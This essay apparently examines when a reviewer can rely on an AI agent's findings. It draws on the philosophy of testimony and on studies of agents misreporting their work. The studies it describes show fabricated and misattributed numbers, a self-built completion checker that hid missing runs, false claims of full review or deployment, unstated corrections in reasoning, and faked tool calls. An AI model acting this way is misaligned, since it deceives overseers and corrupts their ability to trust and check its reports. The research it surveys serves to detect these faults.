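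An AI system's lack of intentions seems the least troubling objection to taking its word. Jennifer Lackey has pointed out that readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from her diaries, although Plath did not write them to inform the public. A reviewer can perhaps also learn from an AI system's words, even if nobody intended them.

In practice, it matters more whether a source is answerable for what it says. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the user, not the computer. Álvarez and Espinosa contrast a speedometer that fails with a doctor who misses a common disease. Only the doctor deserves blame, and doctors and other witnesses have a reason to be careful because they could lose their reputations. Annette Baier similarly distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. On her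 account, a reviewer can rely on an agent but cannot trust it.

Freiman would trace responsibility back to the people and companies behind the system. This gives a reviewer some protection, because a company whose agents keep misreporting will lose customers. But it does not mean that a person has judged each finding to be true. Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", yet she thinks a traveller who realises that the voice is automatic can go on believing it. In that case somebody at the railway knew the timetable, whereas nobody at the company that built the outage agent has looked at tonight's log or formed a view about (c), that the release caused the timeouts.

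Perhaps a statement can be a reason to believe something even if nobody has formed a view on it. Lackey imagined a woman whose brain damage makes her consistently mistake one animal for another, and who also lies about what she thinks she has seen. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse but says it was a deer. Her statements about animals are nearly always true even though her beliefs about them are nearly always false. Lackey concluded that a hearer can gain knowledge from her, because knowledge from testimony requires reliable statements, not a speaker who knows. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) draws on this to argue that theories of testimony might apply to some machines whatever goes on inside them, though Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons.

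If a surgeon cured the woman's eyesight and nothing else, she would begin to say false things about every animal she saw. A hearer who knew only that she had always been right would not expect this. An AI system's good record may similarly depend on a condition its user doesn't know about, such as the logs all being in one format.

Freiman proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, for statements that a person takes in much as they would a human's. An AI system must have generated the statement, and no other human can have been directly involved in delivering it. The outage report qualifies. A smartphone reading out a brother's text message doesn't, because it passes on the brother's testimony, and neither does a defibrillator playing a recorded instruction, because a person composed the words.

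Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that new categories of this sort do little to answer people's questions about AI systems, such as when to rely on them. The objection seems fair, because a false report can meet Freiman's conditions for how a statement arises and how it comes across, just as a correct one can. Freiman adds truth as a separate requirement for knowledge, but the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the report is true. Bell proposes instead that we reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, wherever the two are alike in the respects that matter, without claiming that it is one. An engineer could then ask the same questions about an agent's report that she would ask about a new contractor's, while remembering that the agent has no reputation to protect.

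### Reasons that cancel the default

The argument for default acceptance also assumes that the reviewer has no stronger reason against the finding. Philosophers use the term *defeater* for a reason that removes a hearer's right to accept what they are told. Some defeaters are evidence that the finding is false. If a server that never received the release was also timing out, the engineer has a defeater for (c), however good the agent usually is. Other defeaters are reasons to doubt the source. If she learns that the agent could open only half of the log, she no longer has a reason to think 412 is the right count, even though she has no evidence that it is wrong.

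Some reasons to doubt an AI system's word are specific to language models. They sometimes produce fluent but false sentences, a fault known as hallucination. Bell mentions another problem, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user. If an engineer asks, "Was it the release?" and the model answers "yes", she should give that answer less weight than if she had asked what went wrong and the model had named the release.

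Outsiders can also tamper with a system's input. Koskinen describes a small, brightly coloured patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image-recognition programs report a toaster almost regardless of what else is in the picture. A person looking at the same picture is not fooled. A reviewer who knows that strangers can write to the files an agent reads, such as a log of whatever visitors type, has a reason to doubt the agent's findings that would hardly arise with a human investigator.

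Burge did not think that people's lies and mistakes cancel the default of accepting what they say, so the fact that AI systems hallucinate may not be reason enough to doubt every finding. Whether it is depends on how often the system makes errors of the relevant kind. Default acceptance was supposed to spare the reviewer from having to know that, but it no longer does once the reviewer has heard about hallucination, as every user has.

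One reply is that readers can filter what they are told. Iizuka works through a simple model. Suppose that a fraction *a* of a system's statements are true, and that a reader judges each statement correctly with probability *b*, believing the ones that seem true and ignoring the rest. The chance that a statement the reader believes is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

A mediocre source can be useful to a reader who judges its statements well. If only 60 percent of the statements are true but the reader judges 90 percent of them correctly, about 93 percent of what the reader believes will be true. Out of 100 statements, the reader believes 58, of which 54 are true, and rejects 6 true ones.

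The result depends heavily on *b*. If the reader does no better than chance, 60 percent of the believed statements are true, the same as with no filter. Iizuka doesn't claim that readers can filter AI output well. He points out that a machine's false statements may lack the signals that help people recognize false statements from each other, and that users who think of a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signals. The engineer could probably spot an absurd count of timeouts, but she is much less likely to tell 412 from 421 by reading the sentence, and she most needs to catch plausible mistakes like that.

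### Treating the system as an instrument

If an AI system isn't a witness, a reviewer might treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer. Iizuka discusses Ernest Sosa's account, on which a person may believe what an instrument shows if it is reliable in the situation and the person has good grounds for assuming so. Those grounds can be past experience with the instrument or the word of somebody who knows it. This is close to Hume's position on human testimony, and it doesn't let the reviewer trust the system by default.

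A person who treats a report this way reads it as they would a clock. When a clock shows 1:55:06, they conclude that it is about five to two, which Iizuka calls taking the output "not at face value". An engineer can read (c) the same way. She starts from the fact that the agent printed "the release caused the timeouts" and asks what such a sentence usually indicates when this agent prints it.

The comparison with clocks doesn't hold for small errors. A clock that runs a few seconds slow is nearly right, and its user can allow for the error. But if an AI system reports that a release caused timeouts when a failing disk did, its finding isn't even approximately right. For most findings written in prose, it is more useful to know how often they are wrong than by how much.

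Another difference between a thermometer and a language model is that somebody understands how the thermometer works. Paul Humphreys argued in 2009 that some computer processes are *essentially opaque* to people, meaning that human limits prevent anyone from knowing everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. A person can overcome ordinary opacity by learning. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, which were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen applies the idea to AI systems whose own developers cannot fully explain how they reach their results.

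Juan Durán and Nico Formanek answered the worry about opacity in 2018 with what they call *computational reliabilism*. On their view, scientists may rely on an opaque process if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They list four kinds of support:

- tests of whether the program runs as its makers intended and whether its results fit the world;
- tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions;
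- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts.

People can examine all four without seeing inside the process, and an engineer could ask for the same things about an outage agent. Brown's patch shows a limit. An image program might pass thousands of tests on ordinary photographs and still report a toaster when somebody sticks the patch on a table. Evidence of reliability covers the conditions in which people gathered it, and perhaps similar ones.

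Koskinen's objection goes further. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use AI. But she thinks science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work, and that scientists have always relied on this trust when using instruments they don't understand. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the people who built it, who can. If an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody fully understands it, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what it produces. Scientists rely on such systems anyway, and Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of what justifies this.

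Uwe Peters replied in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) that scientists can do much AI-based research with models that aren't opaque, and that people can take full responsibility for a system without fully understanding it. He added that requiring full understanding would give developers an excuse to disown what they had built.

Peters seems right about responsibility. Drug companies are responsible for medicines whose workings they don't fully understand, and patients are better off for it. But Koskinen also wants the responsible person to be informed, and a developer who has tested an agent on a thousand past outages is informed about its error rate, not about tonight's finding. That may be enough for a reviewer, who can sometimes check a result without understanding the process that produced it. The engineer, for example, can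 count the timeouts without knowing how the agent counted them. Koskinen's problem is most serious for findings that nobody can check independently, such as a pattern in data that no human analyst can see.

### Knowledge from a computer's proof

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinite number of possible maps to a finite set of cases, still far too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them. According to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, the project took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and this was the first major theorem whose proof used a computer.

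*Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'* describes a traditional view on which a proof gives knowledge that is certain and *a priori*, meaning that it doesn't rest on experience. On this view, a proof is also surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go over the whole of it. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof doesn't fit this view because no person had surveyed it. He argued that mathematicians were relying on a kind of experiment, in which they ran a machine and observed its output, so they knew the theorem partly through experience. One difficulty for his argument is that mathematicians have always relied on long calculations by hand, and their confidence in those also comes partly from experience of how often people make mistakes.

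Burge once thought that someone could know a result a priori just by reading it. On this view, perception only gives the reader the words, and the right to believe them comes from understanding them. He extended the idea to computer proofs in a 1998 paper. By 2011 he had changed his mind and held that beliefs from testimony always rest partly on perception (Graham 2018, *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*). He still defended the Acceptance Principle, which doesn't depend on the abandoned claim.

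The dispute matters less to a reviewer than it might seem, because it concerns what kind of support a belief has, and Burge never held that a priori support rules out mistakes. Whoever is right, someone who accepts the four-colour theorem based on a computer's output is relying on the program having no bugs and the machine having run it correctly. A reviewer can ask whether both are true, and proof assistants such as Lean now make that question easier to answer.

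### What a reader loses without the reasoning

A reader who accepts a true conclusion without its reasoning may not learn why it is true. Checking the cases of the four-colour theorem rules out a map that needs five colours, but it gives little insight into why four are enough. Ana Caraiani's complaint about AI proofs, that mathematicians need to know why a result is true as well as whether it is, also applies here.

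In practical work, the greater loss from not knowing the reasons for a conclusion is often that you can't tell when it stops holding. Suppose the release caused the timeouts because it cut the number of database connections, which does harm only when traffic is heavy. An engineer who knows that the release was to blame, but not why, can't foresee that the same version may be safe on a small internal service, or that next month's release will fail too if it contains the same setting.

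Knowing the reasoning behind a conclusion also helps people recognise defeaters. If a colleague mentions the next morning that somebody changed the network settings overnight, an engineer who accepted (c) without the reasoning may not see that the remark matters. Burge's principle lets people go on believing until they have a stronger reason not to, but it doesn't help them recognise such a reason when they have one.

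A reviewer can recover much of this without repeating the derivation by asking the agent which premises (c) rests on and what evidence would count against it. The answer may not describe how the agent reached its conclusion. Koskinen mentions a similar weakness in programs that explain an opaque system's results afterward. Even so, the engineer can test the premises the agent names.

### What either view requires of a reviewer

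In practice, a reviewer needs much the same evidence whether they regard an AI system as a witness or as an instrument. A reviewer who starts from Burge's default knows about hallucination and sycophancy, so they have to find out whether these are common enough in findings of this kind to cancel the default. One who starts from Sosa needs grounds for thinking the system reliable before believing anything it reports. Both need to know how the system did on similar work when someone checked its findings against the facts. They should also look for signs of trouble in the current case, such as a leading question, a file that the agent couldn't open or a log that strangers can write to.

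If colleagues have checked many of the agent's counts against the logs and found almost no mistakes, the engineer may accept (a), the count of 412 timeouts, without opening the log, provided that nothing looks unusual tonight. If nobody has tested the agent's explanations of outages, she has little reason to accept (c) on its word. She may still undo the release, but because of the recorded times and because undoing it would do little harm if (c) is wrong. She has no such grounds for (e). A message telling customers that their data are safe is hard to take back, and she shouldn't send it on the word of an agent whose searches nobody has tested.

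## Whether the report matches the record

People have to compare an agent's reports with the records to find out how far they can rely on its counts. In 2026 several research groups did this for agents that write software and scientific papers. They often found mismatches, even in short, apparently factual statements such as "I ran the test and it passed."

A reviewer who reads an agent's statement that a test passed has not seen the test's output, even though the test leaves output that anyone can read. The agent may never have run the test. It may have run it on an earlier version of the program and then changed the code. Or it may have run the test ten times, seen it fail nine times, and mentioned only the pass.

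*Fabrication* is reporting a result that nothing produced. *Misattribution* is attaching a real result to the wrong thing, such as another run, version or quantity. *Selective reporting* is picking one real result from several, describing it correctly, and leaving out the rest. Any of the three could lead a reviewer to put a broken program into use.

*Provenance* is the traceable path from a finding back to the run, file or source that produced it. For the 412 timeouts, it would include the server, the log file and the search that the agent ran on it. An engineer who follows this path will find no source for the number if the agent invented it, or will find that it came from the wrong server or night if the agent misattributed it.

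Following the path won't expose selective reporting, because it leads to a pass that really happened. Suppose a faulty program passes a test one time in five by luck. An agent that runs the test ten times has an 89 percent chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The reviewer has to know about the other nine runs to judge how strong the evidence from a reported pass is.

A full log of an agent's work doesn't by itself show which evidence supports each finding. The log may contain forty test runs without showing which one "it passed" in the report refers to. Rasheed and colleagues discuss W3C PROV, a standard format for recording which data, activities and people or programs produced a file. The format helps people repeat the work, but it doesn't link each claim in a report to its evidence.

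### Papers that don't match their own files

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested AI agents on unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all connected with US national laboratories, proposed fifteen unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and said what a good solution would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all fifteen problems with no time limit, and submitted 135 papers with their code and logs. An AI judge audited each submission for integrity before assessing its completeness and scientific merit.

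Only 21 of the 135 passed the integrity audit, and none met the full standard. Among the 114 that failed, the judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. It found only two in which the agent had typed results into the code and presented them as computed.

A submission failed if it missed a single integrity criterion. If meeting 90 percent of the criteria had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed. The verdicts also depend on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was one of the nine agents and had the most passes. In a sample of 30 submissions, a second AI judge passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did.

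Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, once produced a misleading result without inventing anything. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing. A reviewer could confirm the "41/41" in that output but would be wrong to conclude that the agent had carried out its plan.

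In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used the same submissions to check whether agents had invented their numbers. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. They excluded 45 that were not results, such as settings, and traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 6 had no source and 47 appeared to be misattributed, because the files contained them only for a different experiment, metric or run. After the researchers adjusted for how they had drawn the sample, the misattributed share of unsupported numbers was about four in five.

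One paper reported a standard deviation from the files as an error rate. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline it was compared against. A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line showing that some step had taken 1.57 seconds. The six numbers with no source weren't necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and an agent may also calculate a figure while writing and never save it.

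### Why searching for the number isn't enough

Searching an agent's files for a reported number catches few unsupported numbers. On these papers, that test accepted 87 to 95 percent of them. A misattributed number is in the files by definition, so a search will find it. Large files also contain most short numbers. If an agent's files hold 3,000 results, each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 three-digit decimals from 0.000 to 0.999, an invented three-digit decimal has a 95 percent chance of matching at least one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88 percent still matched a number in the files.

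These chance matches also cast some doubt on the four-in-five figure. An invented number would usually turn up somewhere in the files, so the annotators could have classed it as misattributed. This may have happened with the 1.57. The baseline's score looks more like a real misattribution, because it measures the right quantity for the wrong method. Misattribution was probably common in these papers, but the split between misattribution and fabrication is less certain than the count makes it appear.

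The researchers also built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It is an ordinary program with fixed rules, not a language model. It accepts as evidence only files that programs wrote, such as data tables and logs, and ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes. For each reported number, it compares the nearby words in the paper with the words that label each matching number in the files. If *C* is the set of words near the reported number and *E* is the set of words labelling an entry, the score is

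|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of words that appear in either. If the sentence supplies four words, the label has three, and they share two, the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.45, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

A number can score high by luck, so the checker repeats the process with ten decoys, false values just above and below the real one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than every decoy. If a decoy scores as high, the files contain so many similar entries that the match is weak evidence.

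The checker certified one paper's entropy of 0.8749 bits because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and no decoy scored as high. It did not certify another paper's result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the files, and the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

The checker certified 85 of the labelled results, and the annotators had traced 78 of these to the right source (92 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 84 to 97). The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the evidence that the annotators had seen. The model accepted many more of the sound numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker.

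The checker certifies only about 23 percent of results, and most of the others are sound too. In the papers set aside for a final test, annotators traced 57 percent of the uncertified numbers to the right source. The figure was 72 percent in the papers used earlier. The checker tends to miss sound numbers when a sentence reports several at once or when the files contain many near-identical results.

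A result that is "not verified" may therefore still be sound. A reviewer who deleted every uncertified number would delete more sound results than unsound ones. But a missing certificate is weak evidence of a problem. In the final test, 43 percent of uncertified results lacked support, compared with about a third of all results. That is a reason for a person to check the number, but not to accuse anyone of making it up.

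A paper's main numbers may also be more reliable than the rest. The AI judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly for integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers, against 63 percent of Sol's. The judge looked at only a few of the main numbers in each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reported those correctly and was less careful with the others, though they haven't labelled enough of its numbers to be sure.

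Even a certified number may be the best of many results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the improvement they claimed remained once the selection was removed from the comparison. A provenance check would not have caught this, because each number came from a real run.

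### Giving an auditor the trace

A program that matches numbers can't check a finding such as "the model never saw the test data". Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested whether AI auditors could check a wider range of findings. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves its actions, code and results at regular checkpoints, in a history called a trace. The researchers took 50 findings from its work on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They asked an AI auditor to identify the altered ones, and repeated the test with different selections.

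They scored the auditor with a measure called F1. If *P* is the share of flagged findings that really were altered, and *R* is the share of altered findings that the auditor flagged, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The best auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of altered findings caught with the share of flags that are right, so an auditor that flagged all 50 findings, half of them altered, would score 0.667. The score of 0.268 means the auditor missed most of the altered findings when it had only the report.

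A trace is less useful if the relevant part is hard to find. Auditors scored lower on the traces of two other research systems. In one case, the researchers had raised the reported share of the data that included a certain colour of light from 44.3 to 58.7 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the main summary pointed to. In another case, the researchers had deleted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data, and all three auditors missed the deletion. A deleted warning may be especially hard to notice because it leaves no statement in the report to look up.

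The auditors also seemed to help people. Four reviewers had an hour to examine a paper with its code, its trace and an AI auditor, and found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. Four others, who had only the paper and code, averaged 0.25. Eight people is a very small sample, and the study can't separate the benefit of the auditor from that of the trace. The planted errors in both experiments contradicted the trace, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that appear in both the trace and the report.

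### Overstating finished work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents misreport their own work, which planted errors don't show. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they examined 435 reports that agents had written for software developers in real working sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work and running real checks.

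One agent ran a tool that looks for errors in code and reported "All clean", but it had filtered the tool's output down to a line showing only that the check had run. Another agent reported that a repaired service was "deployed and healthy" after a health check of an older version, when the repaired one had not yet started. A third agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and inferred that it would also work with the real service. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

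Agents also exaggerate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line of it, but in 68 percent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. An AI judge classified the reports from these incomplete runs. In 53 percent of them the agent claimed to have read everything, and in about another 27 percent it didn't mention the gap.

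Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates may not apply to everyday work. The results still cast some doubt on (e), that no customer data were affected, since the agent may have left relevant files unopened.

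Developers have begun to look for the problem too. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's published assessments of its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the faults of GPT-5.6 in coding work. OpenAI has blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on training that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

An agent's admission that it failed may be more reliable than its claim to have succeeded. *AgentSWE* (2026) studied coding agents that build other agents. The record did not support nine of the builders' reports, all of which claimed completion. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol described what its final program produced, although it had never run that version. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted failure or partial completion. If training rewards the appearance of success, it pushes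 agents away from admitting failure, which would help explain the difference.

### An agent's account of its own reasoning

A trace often contains the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but that reasoning may not show where a finding came from. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations left out what had driven their answers.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, found a similar gap in how models use tools. They gave models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value 15 percent of the time. In one run, the calculator gave 5 for 2 × 3. The model continued with 6, without using the calculator again or mentioning the error. Its final answer was correct, but its written steps did not explain why it did not use the calculator's result.

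Models replaced the wrong value without saying so in 10 to 85 percent of the cases where the researchers could tell what had happened to it. The researchers looked for acknowledgements by searching for phrases that would show the model had noticed the error, so they may have missed some. They also couldn't see any reasoning that a model didn't return. The experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can omit the step that determined the answer, but it doesn't show that written reasoning is usually false.

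Even when a program saves the calculator's output and the model's reasoning in the same file, only the output is part of the record, because the model wrote the reasoning itself. If an agent writes in its working notes that it checked the log twice, the engineer should look for two searches in the list of commands.

### When a finding counts as observed

A reviewer can treat a finding as observed if it points to a specific record that the system didn't write itself. For example, "Run 318, on the version now in use, finished with no failures" meets this condition if it links to the output that the test program wrote, but "I ran the test and it passed" does not. The reviewer can open the output, confirm the version and read the result. To rule out selective reporting, the reviewer also needs a list of every run of that test.

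Sometimes an agent can tamper with the record. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. If an agent could have edited a log, the reviewer needs a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

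A number can also match the record and still come from a bad experiment. In one round of a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes, and it grouped them by the first letters of their names. It put every gene whose name began with "CD" in one family, which made no biological sense. A reviewer could have traced the resulting figures to real files and found them all copied correctly. Queen and colleagues report that an audit after the round found the error by examining how the agent had defined a family.

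## What a track record licenses

A hospital laboratory tests its blood analyser against reference standards, such as samples with known values, and then relies on its readings for patients without repeating every test. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe this as moving the check from the individual result to the tool. An engineer who wants to use the outage agent's counts without opening the log every night hopes to do the same.

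A *track record* is the measured rate at which a source's findings of a given type have proved correct when somebody checked them. If an engineer has used the agent for a year and remembers no mistakes, that isn't a track record, because perhaps nobody looked for any.

### When past results carry over

Lotz and Wenzel name two conditions for validating a tool once and then relying on it: the task has to stay the same, and the validation data have to represent that task. An AI agent can go wrong in more ways than such a tool.

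A good record at counting log lines doesn't support the agent's explanations of outages, which are a different task. It also doesn't support counts from a new supplier's logs if the agent misreads their format. The record applies only to the same version of the system, including its model, instructions and tools. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the record no longer applies to the system the engineer is using.

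A track record justifies trust only if the people who compiled it could notice errors. Even expert judgment can be a poor standard. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, so one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

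Finally, the findings that people checked must resemble the ones they didn't. This condition often fails, because people tend to check whatever looks odd, matters most or is easiest to check. Sometimes they also choose which results to publish. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

Lotz and Wenzel doubt that anyone can yet validate a research agent the way an analyser is validated, because the agent gets a different task every time. One approach they discuss is to validate each tool the agent uses, but that leaves the agent's choices untested. For example, the company could validate the program that counts log lines, but the agent would still decide which server's log to run it on.

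Their doubt seems right for whole reports but less so for single findings. No two outages are alike, but nearly every outage report contains counts of log lines, and colleagues can test those counts as a group, including the choice of log. Causes like (c) would be harder to test this way, because their premises change from one outage to the next.

The conditions can't require everything to be identical, since nobody has tested the agent on tonight's log. A difference matters if it could change the error rate. A log ten times longer than usual might lead the agent to skim, but a new date at the top probably doesn't matter. When the engineer can't tell whether a difference matters, she can check a few counts under the new conditions before relying on the old record.

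### How many checks are enough

Suppose colleagues pick 300 of the agent's past counts at random, compare each with its log and find no mistakes. The agent may still miscount occasionally. If its true error rate is *p*, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance of 300 correct counts in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

An agent that gets 1 percent of its counts wrong has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of getting all 300 right, and an agent with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. The clean result therefore supports an error rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes how the test performs over many uses, not the chance that this agent's error rate is below 1 percent, which also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand.

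The same reasoning works for any number of checks, *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the *rule of three*, 30 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below about 10 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 percent. The rule applies only when the checkers find no errors. One error in 300 checks raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

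A clean record is weaker evidence if the checking was careless. If colleagues notice only half of the errors, 300 clean checks support an error rate below 2 percent rather than 1 percent. The evidence is also weaker if the checked counts could share a fault. An agent that misreads a server's time zone will probably get every count from that server wrong, so 300 correct counts from one server are much weaker evidence than 300 from different servers.

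In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported 112 bugs in Firefox and that all of them were real. If the 112 were a random sample of such reports, the rule of three would put the rate of false ones below about 2.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

That record covers a narrow kind of finding. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to the type of bug. These were mistakes in how a program handles memory, which an ordinary testing tool can detect when the program runs, so much of the credit belongs to the tool. There may be no such tool for a flaw that lets the wrong person open a page, and we could infer little from 112 memory bugs about how often the model reports such a flaw where none exists.

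Even if an agent is rarely wrong, a report with many of its findings may well contain a mistake. If 1 percent of an agent's counts are wrong and a report contains 50 of them, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An engineer can reasonably rely on any one of these counts without assuming that all 50 are correct.

### Why one rate for a whole system misleads

Suppose colleagues check 1,000 of the agent's findings and discover that 1 percent of the 900 counts and 30 percent of the 100 causes are wrong. That makes 39 errors, so the agent's maker could truthfully advertise it as 96 percent accurate. An engineer who applied that figure to (c) would put the chance of error at 4 percent instead of 30.

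The group of past findings that a reviewer uses to judge a new one is its *reference class*. Any finding belongs to many. Line (a) is one of the agent's findings, one of its counts, one of its counts from very long logs, and one of its counts from a service that was failing at the time. The narrower classes resemble tonight's case more closely but contain fewer checked examples. If only 12 of the 300 correct counts came from failing services, those 12 support an error rate below about 22 percent. (The rule of three would give 25, because it is too rough for so small a sample.)

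No formula determines which class of findings to use. It makes sense to separate findings when there is reason to expect different error rates. A failing service is one such reason, because it may lose log lines or write them late. Separating findings without such a reason, for example by day of the week, only discards evidence.

A system that rarely makes one kind of error may often make another. Lotz and Wenzel cite research in which language models that searched the web rarely invented references, but roughly a quarter to a half of their citations pointed to a real, relevant source that didn't support the claim. A reviewer who had checked only whether the references existed would have an excellent track record for the models but wouldn't know how often the sources failed to support the claims.

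### Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws

The largest public record of this kind comes from software security. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. The programme's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms, which reproduce each flaw themselves, had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 percent) as real.

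About 94 percent of the reviewed candidates were real, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590, which no outside firm had reviewed, because the reviewed sample wasn't random. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic sorted the bugs first and sent the most severe ones to human reviewers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the rate may mostly reflect the quality of the best candidates. If the 6,376 reviewed candidates had been chosen at random, the rate could safely be applied to the rest, with a margin of sampling error of only about 0.6 percentage points. Reviewing more candidates chosen the same way would shrink the margin of error without removing this bias.

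About 1,900 of the unreviewed candidates are false if 94 percent are real, and about 9,500 are false if only 70 percent are real. In either case, the firms could have confirmed 94.2 percent of the candidates they reviewed. The difference matters to the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers. Anthropic had sent them 3,225 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, sometimes at their request. About 190 of these would be false if 94 percent were real, and about 970 if 70 percent were.

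Some evidence suggests that 70 percent is too pessimistic. According to Help Net Security, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 candidates by 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical, and that 1,587 of them were real. Subtracting the second set of figures from the first leaves 148 candidates with lower ratings, of which 139 (94 percent) were real. So less severe candidates were apparently no less likely to be real. But this group is small, and the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same reviews.

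The rate hasn't fallen since then. Between May and November the firms confirmed 4,283 of the 4,476 further candidates they reviewed, or about 96 percent. But Anthropic was adding new candidates during that time, and its counts combine several models, so the later batch may have come from better models. Reviewing a random sample of 300 unreviewed candidates would measure the rate to within about five percentage points, enough to tell 94 percent from 70.

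The type of software may also matter. Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models do best on material like their training data, such as popular open-source projects. They expect worse results on medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks' software. If they are right, a hospital that runs the same model on its infusion pumps' code can't assume the 94.2 percent figure applies there. They also complained in April that nobody outside the company could judge the model without knowing how often it raised false alarms. The dashboard now reports that rate, but only for the reviewed candidates.

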